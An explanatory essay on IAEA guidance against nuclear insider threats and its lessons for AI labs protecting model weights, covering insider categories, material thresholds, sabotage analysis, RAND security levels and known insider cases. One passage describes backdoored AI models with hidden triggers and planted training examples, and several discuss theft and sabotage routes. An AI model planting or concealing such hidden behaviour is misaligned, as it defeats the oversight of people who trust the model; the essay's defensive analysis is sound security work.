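# IAEA insider threat guidance and trustworthiness programs at nuclear facilities, and what AI labs can take from them

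## The insider problem and the IAEA's guidance on it

In nuclear security, an insider is a person with authorized access to a site, its systems or its sensitive information who could commit or assist a malicious act. A reactor operator, a guard, a contractor's welder and a visiting government inspector all count as insiders, though almost none of them will ever do anything wrong. Facilities take the few exceptions seriously because some sites hold material that could be used in a nuclear explosive, and sabotage of a reactor or a fuel store could release radioactivity.

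The main international text on the insider problem is *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in January 2020 as number 8-G (Rev. 1) of its Nuclear Security Series. The IAEA is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. The guidance is for governments, their regulators, and operators (the organizations licensed to run nuclear facilities). It covers theft of nuclear material, which the IAEA calls "unauthorized removal", and sabotage.

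Fences, gates and intrusion alarms protect a site by detecting someone who enters without permission and slowing that person down until guards arrive. An employee passes through the same barriers every working day with a valid badge, so detection has to recognize a wrong act by someone who is allowed to be there, which is much harder. Delay also helps less. An intruder who has cut through a fence has only minutes to act, while an employee can disable one pump in March and its backup in June, or commit a single small act and wait to see whether anybody reacts. Even after an alarm, investigators have to find the insider among many colleagues who had the same access and equally good reasons to be there. Security planners often trace an intruder's path and compare the time it takes with the time guards need to respond. The IAEA concedes that this method may not fit insiders, whose acts may follow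 no predictable sequence.

### Advantages, motives and categories

The IAEA names three advantages that insiders have over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. Access covers rooms, equipment, material and computer systems, including systems reached remotely. Authority is the right to carry out operations and, often, to give orders to others. Knowledge can be slight or expert. For example, someone who knows how precisely a site measures its nuclear material can repeatedly take amounts too small for the measurements to reveal. One of these advantages can be enough. The IAEA gives the example of a headquarters manager who has little physical access to the plant but can issue a counterfeit delivery order to an outside location.

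Insiders therefore include staff of every rank, as well as vendors, contractors, firefighters and inspectors with periodic access.

The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives, alone or in combination. Real cases tend to involve more than one. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, collected failures from nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, banks and other guarded places. Their example of mixed motives is Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia partly for the money and partly, according to the US Department of Justice, to demonstrate his intellectual superiority. The man who set off explosives on a South African reactor vessel in 1982, in league with the African National Congress, was probably motivated by ideology. Revenge is the usual explanation when a disgruntled worker damages equipment. Coercion differs from the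 other four because it works on honest people. A criminal who kidnaps an employee's family can coerce someone with no flaw that a background check could find.

The IAEA also sorts insiders by what they do. An unwitting insider has no bad intent and does not know that an adversary is exploiting them, typically through an email with a malicious link that seems to come from a trusted source. The other categories are all insider adversaries, who act knowingly. A passive insider adversary only hands over information, such as the schedule of a shipment, and would probably stop if exposure looked likely. An active, non-violent insider adversary opens a door, ignores an alarm or carries out the theft by stealth. An active, violent one is also willing to use force against other people. An example from outside the nuclear field is the two bodyguards who assassinated the Indian prime minister Indira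 Gandhi in 1984. A person can move from non-violent to violent as events unfold.

These labels matter because different measures stop different types of insider. The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to risk detection but not identification. Such a person might accept that somebody will notice a discrepancy, so long as nobody can tie it to a name. Records of who did what, and when, are therefore a large part of the defense against this group. They do little to stop a violent insider during an attack, when the guard force has to respond as it would to an armed intruder. Character checks don't help against unwitting insiders, because nothing in their character would reveal the threat.

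### What kind of document it is, and what changed in 2020

The IAEA's insider guidance is an Implementing Guide, one of the four levels of the Nuclear Security Series. Fundamentals set out the objective of a national security regime, Recommendations set out what states should do, Implementing Guides explain how they could do it, and Technical Guidance goes into detail on single subjects.

The guide does not bind any state. Experts from member states help IAEA staff draft each text in the series, every member state has 120 days to comment, and a committee of member states' representatives approves the result. The word "should" in the guide is defined as expressing an international consensus that states need to take the measure or an equivalent one. A measure becomes compulsory for an operator only when a national authority writes it into a law, a rule or a license.

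The 2020 text replaced the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2008), and the most important change is in the meaning of "insider". The 2008 guide defined an insider as "an adversary with authorized access", so a manager could believe that a site had none. The 2020 text defines an insider as anyone with authorized access who "could commit, or facilitate the commission of" a criminal or intentional unauthorized act, which means that every site has insiders. It uses "insider adversary" for the old meaning. The new definition comes from the IAEA's 2013 Fundamentals text, but the 2020 guide does not apply it consistently. One passage still describes preventive measures as a way to reduce the number of "potential insiders", which makes sense only under the old definition.

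Bunn and Sagan had objected to the 2008 definition because managers who look for malice will screen for disloyalty and ties to hostile groups, and will miss people who do great harm through bad judgment. They cite John Deutch, who worked on closely guarded secrets while head of the CIA, using a poorly protected computer that was also online. The revision only partly addresses this objection. It describes an unwitting insider as someone whom an adversary exploits, and an insider adversary as someone who acts with awareness, intent and motivation. Deutch fits neither description, because he knew which computer he was using, he meant no harm, and his breach of the rules did not depend on any adversary. Careless people like him may well outnumber malicious ones, as a US security expert quoted by Bunn and Sagan believes, but the guide's categories still don't clearly cover them.

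The other large change is in the coverage of computers. The 2008 list of preventive measures had one sentence on electronic information, while the 2020 text has separate passages on computer systems under prevention, detection, delay and response. The 2020 text also has a passage on people who leave, which the 2008 list lacked. It recommends that the operator cancel their access and change their passwords and door codes.

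The IAEA is also revising the documents above the guide. Its nuclear security recommendations are getting their first update in more than a decade, according to *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), in an account of the guidance committee's work, also lists the Fundamentals text among the documents under revision. The definition of "insider" comes from that text, so it could change again.

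### How the pieces fit together

Preventive measures reduce the number of potential insider adversaries, or their opportunities, before an act begins. Protective measures detect, delay or respond to a malicious act, or limit its consequences. The IAEA arranges the two groups as a funnel, with each stage there because the one before it will miss some people. Screening turns away some applicants before they get access. Further checks catch some of those who develop a motive later. Limits on access, authority and knowledge leave everyone else with few opportunities. If someone acts anyway, the facility tries to detect, delay and respond to the act, and finally to contain the damage or recover the material.

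Some measures belong to both groups, since a camera that detects a theft may also discourage one. The IAEA acknowledges that preventive measures are difficult to evaluate quantitatively. Operators can often quantify the likelihood of detection and the speed of response, so an operator who trusts only numbers will probably underinvest in prevention.

Three principles determine how much of each measure a site needs. The first is the graded approach, under which measures become stricter as the possible consequences and the person's access increase. A network administrator or someone who handles nuclear material should face more frequent and thorough checks than someone in human resources. Nuclear material falls into three categories, with Category I the most dangerous. A known weakness of grading is that an insider can repeatedly take small amounts of less protected, lower-category material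 until the total belongs in a higher category. The IAEA tells operators to plan for this and not to dismiss each small loss as tolerable.

Defence in depth requires an adversary to get past several layers, some administrative (procedures, access rules, inspections) and some technical (locks, sensors, network controls). More layers nearly always help against outsiders, but a layer adds protection against an insider only if the insider's badge, password or position does not already get them through it. This is why the guide relies heavily on compartmentalization, which divides areas, duties, time and information so that one person is unlikely to have everything needed for a malicious act.

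The design basis threat is the state's description of the adversaries that a facility's protection must be able to defeat. It might specify how many attackers there are, what they carry and whether they have help inside. The IAEA wants states to include any credible insider threat in this description, or in a broader national threat assessment, and wants operators to add local conditions such as crime levels or organized hostile groups nearby. This gives designers and inspectors one standard to work to, but the danger is that nobody will build defenses against a threat the state leaves out. Bunn and Sagan report that many nuclear security systems assume only a single insider. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, most respondents considered one insider a highly credible threat, and none said the same of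 a group of insiders. Yet conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database of insider crime. Bunn and Sagan also warn more generally that people at a site that has passed its test against the official threat may come to believe it is secure, when insiders are unusually well placed to find a route that the test did not include.

The IAEA closes its guide with a sequence of steps for evaluating a facility:

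1. Characterize the insiders by their attributes, motives and categories.
2. Identify what needs protection, and rank the targets.
3. Apply preventive measures in layers, following the graded approach.
4. Add protective measures around the targets, starting with the most important.
5. Evaluate both kinds of measure against credible scenarios, including physical attacks, computer attacks and mixtures of the two.
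6. Repeat the evaluation at intervals, or when the threat or the facility changes.

If the measures in step 5 fall short of the criteria, which a national authority usually sets, the operator has to upgrade and re-evaluate them until they pass.

### The joint statement

The guide is not binding, but some states have loosely committed to act on it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) describes a "gift basket" on insider threats, summit jargon for a pledge that willing countries could join, which the United States sponsored at that year's Nuclear Security Summit. In January 2017, the IAEA circulated the pledge to all its member states as the *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats* (2017), numbered INFCIRC/908. Twenty-seven states and the police organization INTERPOL supported it.

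The revised version, the IAEA's *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats* (2024), dates from August 2024 and lists 35 states and INTERPOL. The statement's web page also has a notice from Poland, dated July 2024, which would make 36 states. Only 15 of the states, with INTERPOL, endorsed the new elements in the revision. Nuclear-armed Russia, China, India and Pakistan are not subscribers. NTI (2025) judged most of the eleven circulars from the summits to be dormant, but found that the joint statement, INFCIRC/908, was the notable exception and the only collective pledge that new countries had joined in the previous five years.

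Its content on trustworthiness programs is a fair summary of what practitioners think they contain. A state can define who is eligible for sensitive work, document who is responsible for what, and conduct background checks. Police vetting and medical, psychological, drug, and alcohol testing can take place at the start of employment and continue during it. Colleagues and supervisors detect and report aberrant behavior. Under a "no-fault" process, employees can report a condition of their own that may affect their work, and an assistance program helps them with pressures in their lives. The program also provides regular security training, including on computer security.

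No single measure is obligatory, even for a subscriber. States undertake to reduce insider risks through actions that "may include one or more of the following", and a trustworthiness program is one of the actions listed. A government could keep this commitment by adopting a national policy paper and leaving vetting unchanged. A state can likewise satisfy the commitment added in the 2024 revision by attending a regional meeting. So a long list of subscribers is weak evidence about what nuclear plants do in practice. The regulatory record suggests much room for improvement. NTI (2026) examined 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable nuclear material or nuclear facilities and found that only 26 require employees at nuclear facilities to report suspicious activity, one of the cheapest measures available.

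Most of the statement's practical effect probably comes from the working group that grew out of it, led by Belgium and the United States. According to Christian and McLaughlin's *Assessing the Status of Insider Threat Mitigation at Nuclear and Radiological Facilities* (2024), a first symposium in 2019 identified five areas for further study, five focus groups then drafted guidelines and exercises, and practitioners met for a workshop at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in September 2023. The second symposium, in March 2024, drew participants from more than 50 countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, so interest extends well beyond the subscribers. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's *The U.S. and Belgium advance insider threat mitigation at IAEA conference* (2024) lists gaining more subscribers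 as one aim of the group's future work.

The current plan runs from 2025 to 2027. *Advancing INFCIRC/908 Insider Threat Mitigation International Working Group* (Noonan, Landers and colleagues, 2026) says the steering committee's members are responsible for promoting the planned activities among practitioners, tracking progress and reporting back to the group. It also says the group will revise the plan as new concerns come up.

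### The record, and why AI labs look to this practice

The case for this effort rests on past incidents. According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders committed or helped to commit every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, someone took bulk material covertly and nobody noticed the loss, so they suspect insiders there too. They attribute "many" of the known sabotage incidents to disgruntled workers. They also cite a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study that counted 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, most of them attributed to insiders. In October 2026, NTI wrote that insiders had played a role in "nearly all documented cases" of theft and sabotage combined.

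I would be a mistake to read these statements as statistics.

The number of public cases is small, and neither source gives a total. Bunn and Sagan describe one theft of weapons-usable material, from a Russian plant in 1992, and one failed attempt in 1998, and they draw most of their lessons from outside the nuclear field. Suppose there were twenty thefts with known circumstances, all involving insiders. Even if those twenty were a random sample, the result would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with outsiders acting alone in about one theft in seven. The sample is not random, because it omits thefts that nobody noticed and outsiders who were deterred by perimeter security. A high share of insiders among successful thieves may therefore partly reflect how well that security keeps outsiders out.

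Secrecy limits what is known about insider incidents. Reactor operators routinely share reports of safety accidents and the lessons from them, but in 2014 Bunn and Sagan found no comparable sharing for security incidents. Investigations can also be inconclusive. After sabotage at the Belgian plant Doel in 2014, a seven-year inquiry confirmed that an insider was responsible but could not gather enough evidence to charge anyone. The known cases still support the conclusion that insiders have repeatedly got past protection designed to stop outsiders. Insiders also commit a large fraction of thefts from heavily guarded non-nuclear facilities, and in one database guards were responsible for 41 percent of those insider thefts.

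People concerned with AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, look to this practice because the labs have a similar problem. Many employees need access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The IAEA's definition of an insider already covers someone who never enters the building, since it includes network access and access to sensitive information. Nuclear operators have also had to work out how to plan for betrayal by trusted colleagues without accusing them of it, a problem most employers prefer to avoid. The fit is imperfect because almost everything worth stealing from an AI lab is on computer systems. The IAEA warns that physical barriers may not delay an insider who has privileged access to such systems and can compromise several separate assets remotely at the same time, and for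 these systems it emphasizes prevention, detection and response.

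## Listing what could be stolen or damaged, and by whom

No site can guard everything equally well, so the first task is to list what an adversary might steal or damage, and which insiders could get to it. In its 2018 guide to physical protection, the IAEA expects the operator to identify every potential target for theft or sabotage and protect each one according to the consequences if it were stolen or sabotaged. The balance between the two risks depends on the site. A power reactor that runs on low-enriched fuel holds little that a bomb-maker could use directly, but a lot of radioactive material that a saboteur might release. At a plutonium store, theft is usually the bigger worry.

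The finished list is sensitive too. The IAEA says that only trustworthy people with a need to know should see information such as the location and characteristics of targets. Whoever compiles the list should therefore rank fairly high on the list of insiders, since few others know the site's weaknesses so well.

### Theft: how much of what

The category of nuclear material depends on the element, its isotopes and the quantity. The thresholds come from the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). US export rules use the same table, in the NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* (the NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator). For material that has not been in a reactor, the thresholds are:

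| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched above natural but below 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

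Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The kilogram figures in the table cover only the uranium-235, so 25 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent contains 5 kg and falls in Category I. The boundaries are partly a matter of convention. For example, uranium enriched to 19 percent never rises above Category II, no matter how much a site holds.

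Fuel that has been in a reactor can drop one category while it gives off more than one gray of radiation per hour at a distance of one meter. (A gray measures absorbed dose, and a few grays to the whole body can kill.) The assumption is that the radiation deters thieves. This seems less convincing for insiders, some of whom use shielded containers and handling equipment in their jobs. The deterrent also weakens as the fuel becomes less radioactive.

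Quantities too small for Category III need only "prudent management practice", which makes slow theft a problem. Someone who took 14 g of plutonium every working day would stay below the Category III threshold each time, but would pass 2 kg, the Category I threshold, on the 143rd working day, after about seven months. The IAEA therefore asks operators to consider both abrupt theft, in a single act, and protracted theft, in repeated small amounts, as happened at the Russian plant Luch in 1992. In a protracted theft, the thief can carry each amount out immediately or hide it on site and remove everything at once. Hiding it means passing the exit monitors only once, but searches could find the material before then.

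Whether protracted theft is credible depends on the material's physical form, how the plant uses it, and how much is in process or in storage. Loose powder is much easier to steal in small amounts than a sealed fuel assembly with a serial number. The IAEA also wants operators to list sensitive information and any radioactive material that could go into a dirty bomb.

The thresholds could change because the IAEA is revising the recommendations that contain them. NTI's *Strengthening IAEA Recommendations* (2026) urges member states to use the revision to learn from security practice outside the nuclear sector, so nuclear facilities may also adopt some practices from AI labs.

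### Sabotage: working back from the release

The analysis for sabotage starts from the harm and works back to the equipment, following steps in the IAEA's 2024 technical guidance. There is no table of quantities for sabotage.

The state first defines two thresholds, typically as a radiation dose or an amount of radioactive material released. Above the lower one, the consequences are "unacceptable" and the site needs physical protection. Above the higher one, the site must also place a minimum set of equipment inside specially protected "vital areas". The operator then assesses whether sabotage of the radioactive material on site could exceed either threshold, assuming that no guard, fence or safety system prevents or limits the release. If it could not, the analysis stops. This assumption is sensible because an operator could otherwise cite its existing protection as evidence that the site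 doesn't need any.

If a threshold could be reached, the operator works out what would have to fail. A reactor has to control the chain reaction, remove heat from the core and the stored fuel, and confine radioactive material. The potential targets are the equipment that performs these functions and the actions staff must take to operate it. Analysts put them into a logic model that shows which combinations of failures lead to a release.

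As a simplified example, suppose a pool of used fuel overheats only if pumps A and B both fail, or if the main power supply and the backup diesel generator both fail. Protecting pump A and the diesel generator prevents overheating even if a saboteur destroys everything else, so the site needs only two vital areas instead of four. Protecting pump B and the main supply would also work. The IAEA tells operators to consider how feasible each set of areas is to protect before choosing one.

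The smallest set of vital areas looks less attractive when the operator considers insiders. A technician who services both pump A and the diesel generator already has access to both vital areas, and the site has deliberately spent less on protecting the other two. The operator should probably compare the candidate sets by who works in them as well as by how easy they are to wall off.

Insiders can also choose their moment. If the diesel generator is out for repair on Tuesday, an insider need only cut the main supply that day. The IAEA wants the analysis to cover every state of the plant, including maintenance outages. It also says operators should not count on mobile pumps or generators until a crew has installed and started them. Existing safety studies supply much of the model, but they may need changes to allow for deliberate acts, since one person could disable two independent pumps that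 are very unlikely to break down by chance on the same night.

This work costs least before construction. Designers can put equipment with no safety role outside the vital areas, which the IAEA says can "dramatically reduce" the number of people who need to enter them. They can also put a pump and its backup in different vital areas, so one person is less likely to have access to both.

### Alarms, badge systems and records

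The IAEA tells operators to consider alarms, surveillance cameras, exit monitors, accounting systems and process controls as possible targets. None of these is bomb material, but an insider can attack them to prepare for or hide another malicious act. For example, an accountant can hide a theft of material by altering a batch record, and an administrator can let an unauthorized person through a locked door by adding their name to the badge system.

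Ranking targets only by direct harm is a mistake because it would leave these systems near the bottom of the list. The IAEA gives the example of changing the detection level on an exit monitor. The consequences may look acceptable on their own, but the change is so easy to make that the operator may still have to treat it as unacceptable. Office computers can matter for a similar reason, since an insider might use them to find out when a shipment leaves or how the guards will respond.

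For the same reason, the list of people also includes some who never touch nuclear material. An employee who maintains the monitors, or who can reach the access-control server from home, may be more dangerous than many who work next to the vault.

### From a list to scenarios

A facility can't work out what to fix from lists of targets and insiders alone. The IAEA recommends pairing a target with a defined insider and writing down every action that person would need to take, where each action would happen, and which protective measures the person would encounter.

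A technician at a fuel plant who wants to steal and sell highly enriched uranium powder without using force would have to remove powder from the process line, hide the loss in the records and get past the exit monitor. Removing powder is already part of the job. Hiding the loss might require under-reporting a batch before anyone else weighs it, or help from the accounting office. Getting past the monitor might be easiest during an evacuation, and the IAEA specifically tells operators to include emergencies in their scenarios. Writing out the scenario shows operators what to check, such as whether one person ever weighs a batch alone and whether guards screen people who leave during a fire alarm.

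The number of scenarios grows quickly. A site with 30 targets and 20 insider roles has 600 pairings of target and role. If two insiders from different roles cooperate, there are 5,700 combinations. The IAEA acknowledges that developing enough collusion scenarios is challenging, and suggests evaluating the measures that make collusion difficult instead. This shortcut is reasonable, but it leaves the analysis weakest for conspiracies, which many official threat descriptions also do not cover.

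### The same list for an AI lab

An AI lab can make the same kind of list. The table below is a first attempt, and a lab's own version would be much longer and specific to the company.

| Target | Who needs access | Danger from copying | Danger from tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Researchers, infrastructure engineers, staff who run models for customers | The thief can run the model without the lab's safeguards | Hidden behavior in a model that people trust |
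| Training code and algorithmic secrets | Most researchers and engineers | A rival saves years of research | Flaws that pass into every later model |
| Training data | Data teams, contractors who write or label examples, outside suppliers | Moderate, since much of it is public or for sale | Planted examples that teach the model a hidden behavior |
| Monitoring, logs and access systems | Security staff, IT administrators, vendors of security tools | The thief learns what the lab cannot see | Concealment of all the other acts |
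| Servers and data centers | Cloud staff, hardware technicians, guards | Extraction of weights from the machines | Altered hardware or firmware |

The most detailed public work on these targets is by RAND (2024), a US research organization that interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It concentrated on model weights, partly because they combine the results of expensive computing, data and research in one file. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The other reason is that a thief who runs the model privately avoids the monitoring applied to customers' queries and can train the model further so that it stops refusing requests.

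The other reason was that weights are easier to protect than the alternatives. Large models take up terabytes, and most people who use the weights never need to read them in full. A model's architecture is much smaller, more people need to know it, and it can leave "in the mind of an engineer". Nuclear sites face a similar problem with secret designs, but someone who knows a design still needs the plutonium. Algorithmic secrets are closer to being sufficient, since a rival with enough computing power can use them to train its own model. A lab that protects only its weights therefore leaves out algorithmic secrets, which are valuable and hard to contain.

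RAND deliberately left out tampering, which seems to be the larger gap. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on a US intelligence research program that spent several years trying to find hidden backdoors in AI models. A backdoor stays dormant in normal testing and activates only when a particular trigger appears in the input. One detection method looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, but it works much less well on large models. Another works backward to find the trigger, which takes a lot of computation. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, and they describe completely removing a known backdoor as an unsolved problem.

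They also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, by learning false shortcuts from their training data. This makes it harder to investigate an insider. If a valve at a nuclear plant is in the wrong position, someone or something moved it, but a model may behave strangely on certain inputs without anyone having tampered with it. A real saboteur could therefore plausibly claim that the behavior was an accident of training.

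The list should give contractors and suppliers more space than their job titles suggest. RAND points to code-hosting services, security tools with access to a company's code, and consultants who configure its servers. It also cites attackers who got into the US retailer Target through its heating and ventilation system and stole 110 million customers' financial information. AI agents with an employee's access also belong on the list.

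RAND notes that a recruiter can hide who they work for and invent a cause to suit the employee. The recruiter might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak would slow it down, or tell someone who wants more openness that the public has a right to the model. The IAEA's category of "unwitting insider" doesn't fit such an employee, who knows the act is forbidden but doesn't know it serves a foreign intelligence service. A lab that lists only greedy or disgruntled staff as possible adversaries would overlook people who believe they are doing good.

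### How many people can reach the weights

Public figures on how many people can access model weights are scarce and old. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs that took security most seriously, and that in some sense the labs needed this many. The group included model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally.

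Nevo used a calculation to argue that this was far too many. Suppose a chief executive is 98 percent confident that each of 50 employees would not steal the weights. If the 50 decisions are independent, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. The chance of at least one theft is therefore almost two-thirds.

The calculation shows how quickly small risks add up, but 2 percent per person is hard to accept as an estimate of real behavior. With 300 people, it would imply a chance of less than 0.3 percent that nobody steals anything. Several labs have had access lists of about that size, and there is no publicly confirmed insider theft of their weights. Either the true rate is much lower or thefts have gone unnoticed. To keep the total risk below 5 percent with 300 people, each person could have no more than about a 1 in 5,800 chance of stealing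 the weights. No background check can establish that much confidence in someone, which is a good reason to reduce the number of people with full access.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels for AI labs, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop:

- **Level 1:** amateurs, and attacks that nobody aimed at the lab in particular.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts.
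- **Level 3:** criminal hacking groups, terrorist organizations, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- **Level 4:** most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- **Level 5:** the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

RAND first includes insiders in its threat model at Level 3. It says that the Level 2 model excludes them, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at Level 2. A company could therefore meet every Level 2 requirement without a plan for a dishonest engineer.

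Under the Level 3 benchmark, at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, and only through a system that restricts how much output they can take away. At most 50 should have direct access, on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. The experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought that reduction was unnecessary or unworkable.

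RAND grouped insiders with criminal gangs because it judged that defending against either takes a comparable investment. The grouping works less well for an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service, who has a Level 3 insider's access along with the planning, money and technical help of a Level 4 or 5 attacker. A lab worried about state recruitment should probably aim for at least the Level 4 benchmark, which includes an "advanced" insider program and occasional tests of employees' integrity.

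Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that labs had not comprehensively implemented even the basic step of keeping all copies of the weights in one controlled system. RAND considered Level 5 impossible at the time. Labs have probably improved since then, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments of AI companies relied on public information and publicly available products, which would not reveal how many employees can copy a file.

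### Who decides which insiders count

The state's design basis threat defines the attacks a nuclear site must protect against, and the regulator checks the result. The IAEA acknowledges that even the best measures work only against attackers with limited capabilities, and that an attack exceeding the design basis threat may succeed. The plant's safety systems might still prevent a release of radioactive material.

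AI labs have largely decided for themselves which attackers their security must stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its May 2025 version, did not require the ASL-3 security standard to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who could request more access. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's security levels. It recommended Level 2, which RAND had not designed to stop insiders, for some dangerous capabilities, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Both companies have since revised these documents, so the exclusions may have changed.

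Such exclusions have some merit. A company that states what it can't stop is more useful to the public than one that claims to stop everybody, and a standard that no lab can meet would have little effect. But Anthropic's 2025 exclusion covers the people nuclear guidance starts from, employees whose jobs give them access to the most valuable thing on the site. A nuclear operator could not exclude these employees from the threat it plans for just because it found them too difficult to defend against.

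States can define the threat unrealistically, as the widespread assumption of a single insider shows. They usually keep the design basis threat secret, so the public can't judge whether it is strict enough, although a regulator can check that the operator meets it. AI labs publish the threat they have chosen to defend against, but the public mostly has to take their word that the defenses exist.

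Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check companies' claims, including those about protecting models from theft. The lowest of their four assurance levels corresponds to the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors would compare a company's practices with outside standards as well as with its own policies. An audit against only the company's own policies could miss insider threats if those policies don't cover them.

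### The known cases

There are few public cases involving AI companies, and neither prosecutors nor the company has said in any of them that an insider stole the weights of a leading model.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material about the company's AI chips and computing systems between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice. Prosecutors said Ding pasted text from internal files into a notes program on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. They also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance to make it look as if Ding, who was in China, was at work. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In the IAEA's terms, this was protracted theft, and the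 badge record was a supporting system that an insider can corrupt.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024, accusing the intern of maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model, and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Because interns are among the most junior insiders, the case supports the IAEA's advice to consider every rank.

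TechSpot reported in October 2026 on the arrest of an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an OpenAI conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty.

The targets in the three cases were hardware and software secrets, a training run and, if the allegation is true, private conversations. A lab that listed only its weights would have missed all of them. Three cases are too few to show what insiders usually go after, especially since companies have good reasons to keep such incidents quiet.

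Weights have leaked in other ways. RAND cited reports that Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and judged that at least one of them was a leading model when it leaked. Meta had given LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, so the person who posted it online may well have had permission to hold it. The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed expert review, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Both can be true if passing on a legitimately received file doesn't count as theft. Under the nuclear definition, someone who did this would still be an insider adversary.

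### Missing uranium and copied weights

The lack of confirmed thefts of model weights is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for uranium. A careful enough inventory can reveal that uranium is missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place and working as before. The lab has to notice the copying while it happens, find traces in its logs afterwards, or wait for the model to turn up somewhere else.

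Stolen model weights are also harder to recover than stolen nuclear material. A nuclear facility that detects a theft can still hope to find the material, but someone who steals weights can copy them many times before anyone starts looking. If the lab seized a laptop with the file on it, it still wouldn't know whether other copies existed. Nevo pointed out in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that if someone could use a model to do something terrible, they could still do it after the company had moved on to a better one.

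A lab's target list is incomplete until it includes every copy of the model weights, and new copies may make it out of date within a week. A kilogram of plutonium is in one place at a time, but researchers may have put copies of the weights on several servers for different experiments. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as a way around the main defenses.

It's also unclear how much of a model a thief needs. Nuclear guidance sets thresholds of 2 kg and 5 kg, but nobody has published equivalents for model weights. Models often store each weight in 16 bits, and versions with only 4 bits per weight work reasonably well, so a quarter of the data may be enough. Many models also consist partly of separate "experts", and Nevo suggested that one out of eight could be useful for some purposes. Together, these reductions would shrink a one-terabyte model to about 31 gigabytes, although the second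 is optimistic because experts often share components and may not work well alone. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. As with plutonium, limiting the size of each removal is not enough if a thief can make repeated removals.

Tampering with finished model weights is easier to detect than tampering with pumps and valves, because a lab can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and check later whether anyone has changed even a single number. The fingerprint can't reveal tampering that an insider did during training, because there is no unaltered version of the model to compare against.

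## Vetting people before they get access

Once an operator knows which jobs give access to its most sensitive targets, it can check the people who apply for them. The IAEA recommends three steps. Identity verification confirms that applicants are who they claim to be. The other two steps depend on it, because the records they examine could otherwise belong to someone else. Document verification checks what applicants say about their education, skills and past jobs, for example by contacting schools and former employers. In the trustworthiness assessment, the operator judges the person's integrity, honesty and reliability during hiring and periodically afterwards.

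For the trustworthiness assessment, the IAEA suggests reviewing criminal, financial and medical records, work history, job performance reports, references, social media and what colleagues have noticed. The assessor looks for broken laws or site rules, and for anything that might give the person a motive or let someone else coerce them. Examples include debts, a wage cut, a grudge, "an ideology of concern", addiction, psychiatric conditions and severe unhappiness at home or at work. Most adults would have at least one of these at some point, so an operator can't treat them all as disqualifying. The guide doesn't specify how much debt is too much, or which ideologies are of concern.

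Under IAEA guidance, the state should set a policy on which jobs require a trustworthiness assessment and how assessors reach a decision. National law may also restrict what information an operator can examine. Japan had no formal trustworthiness checks for nuclear workers until the late 2010s, partly because of privacy concerns.

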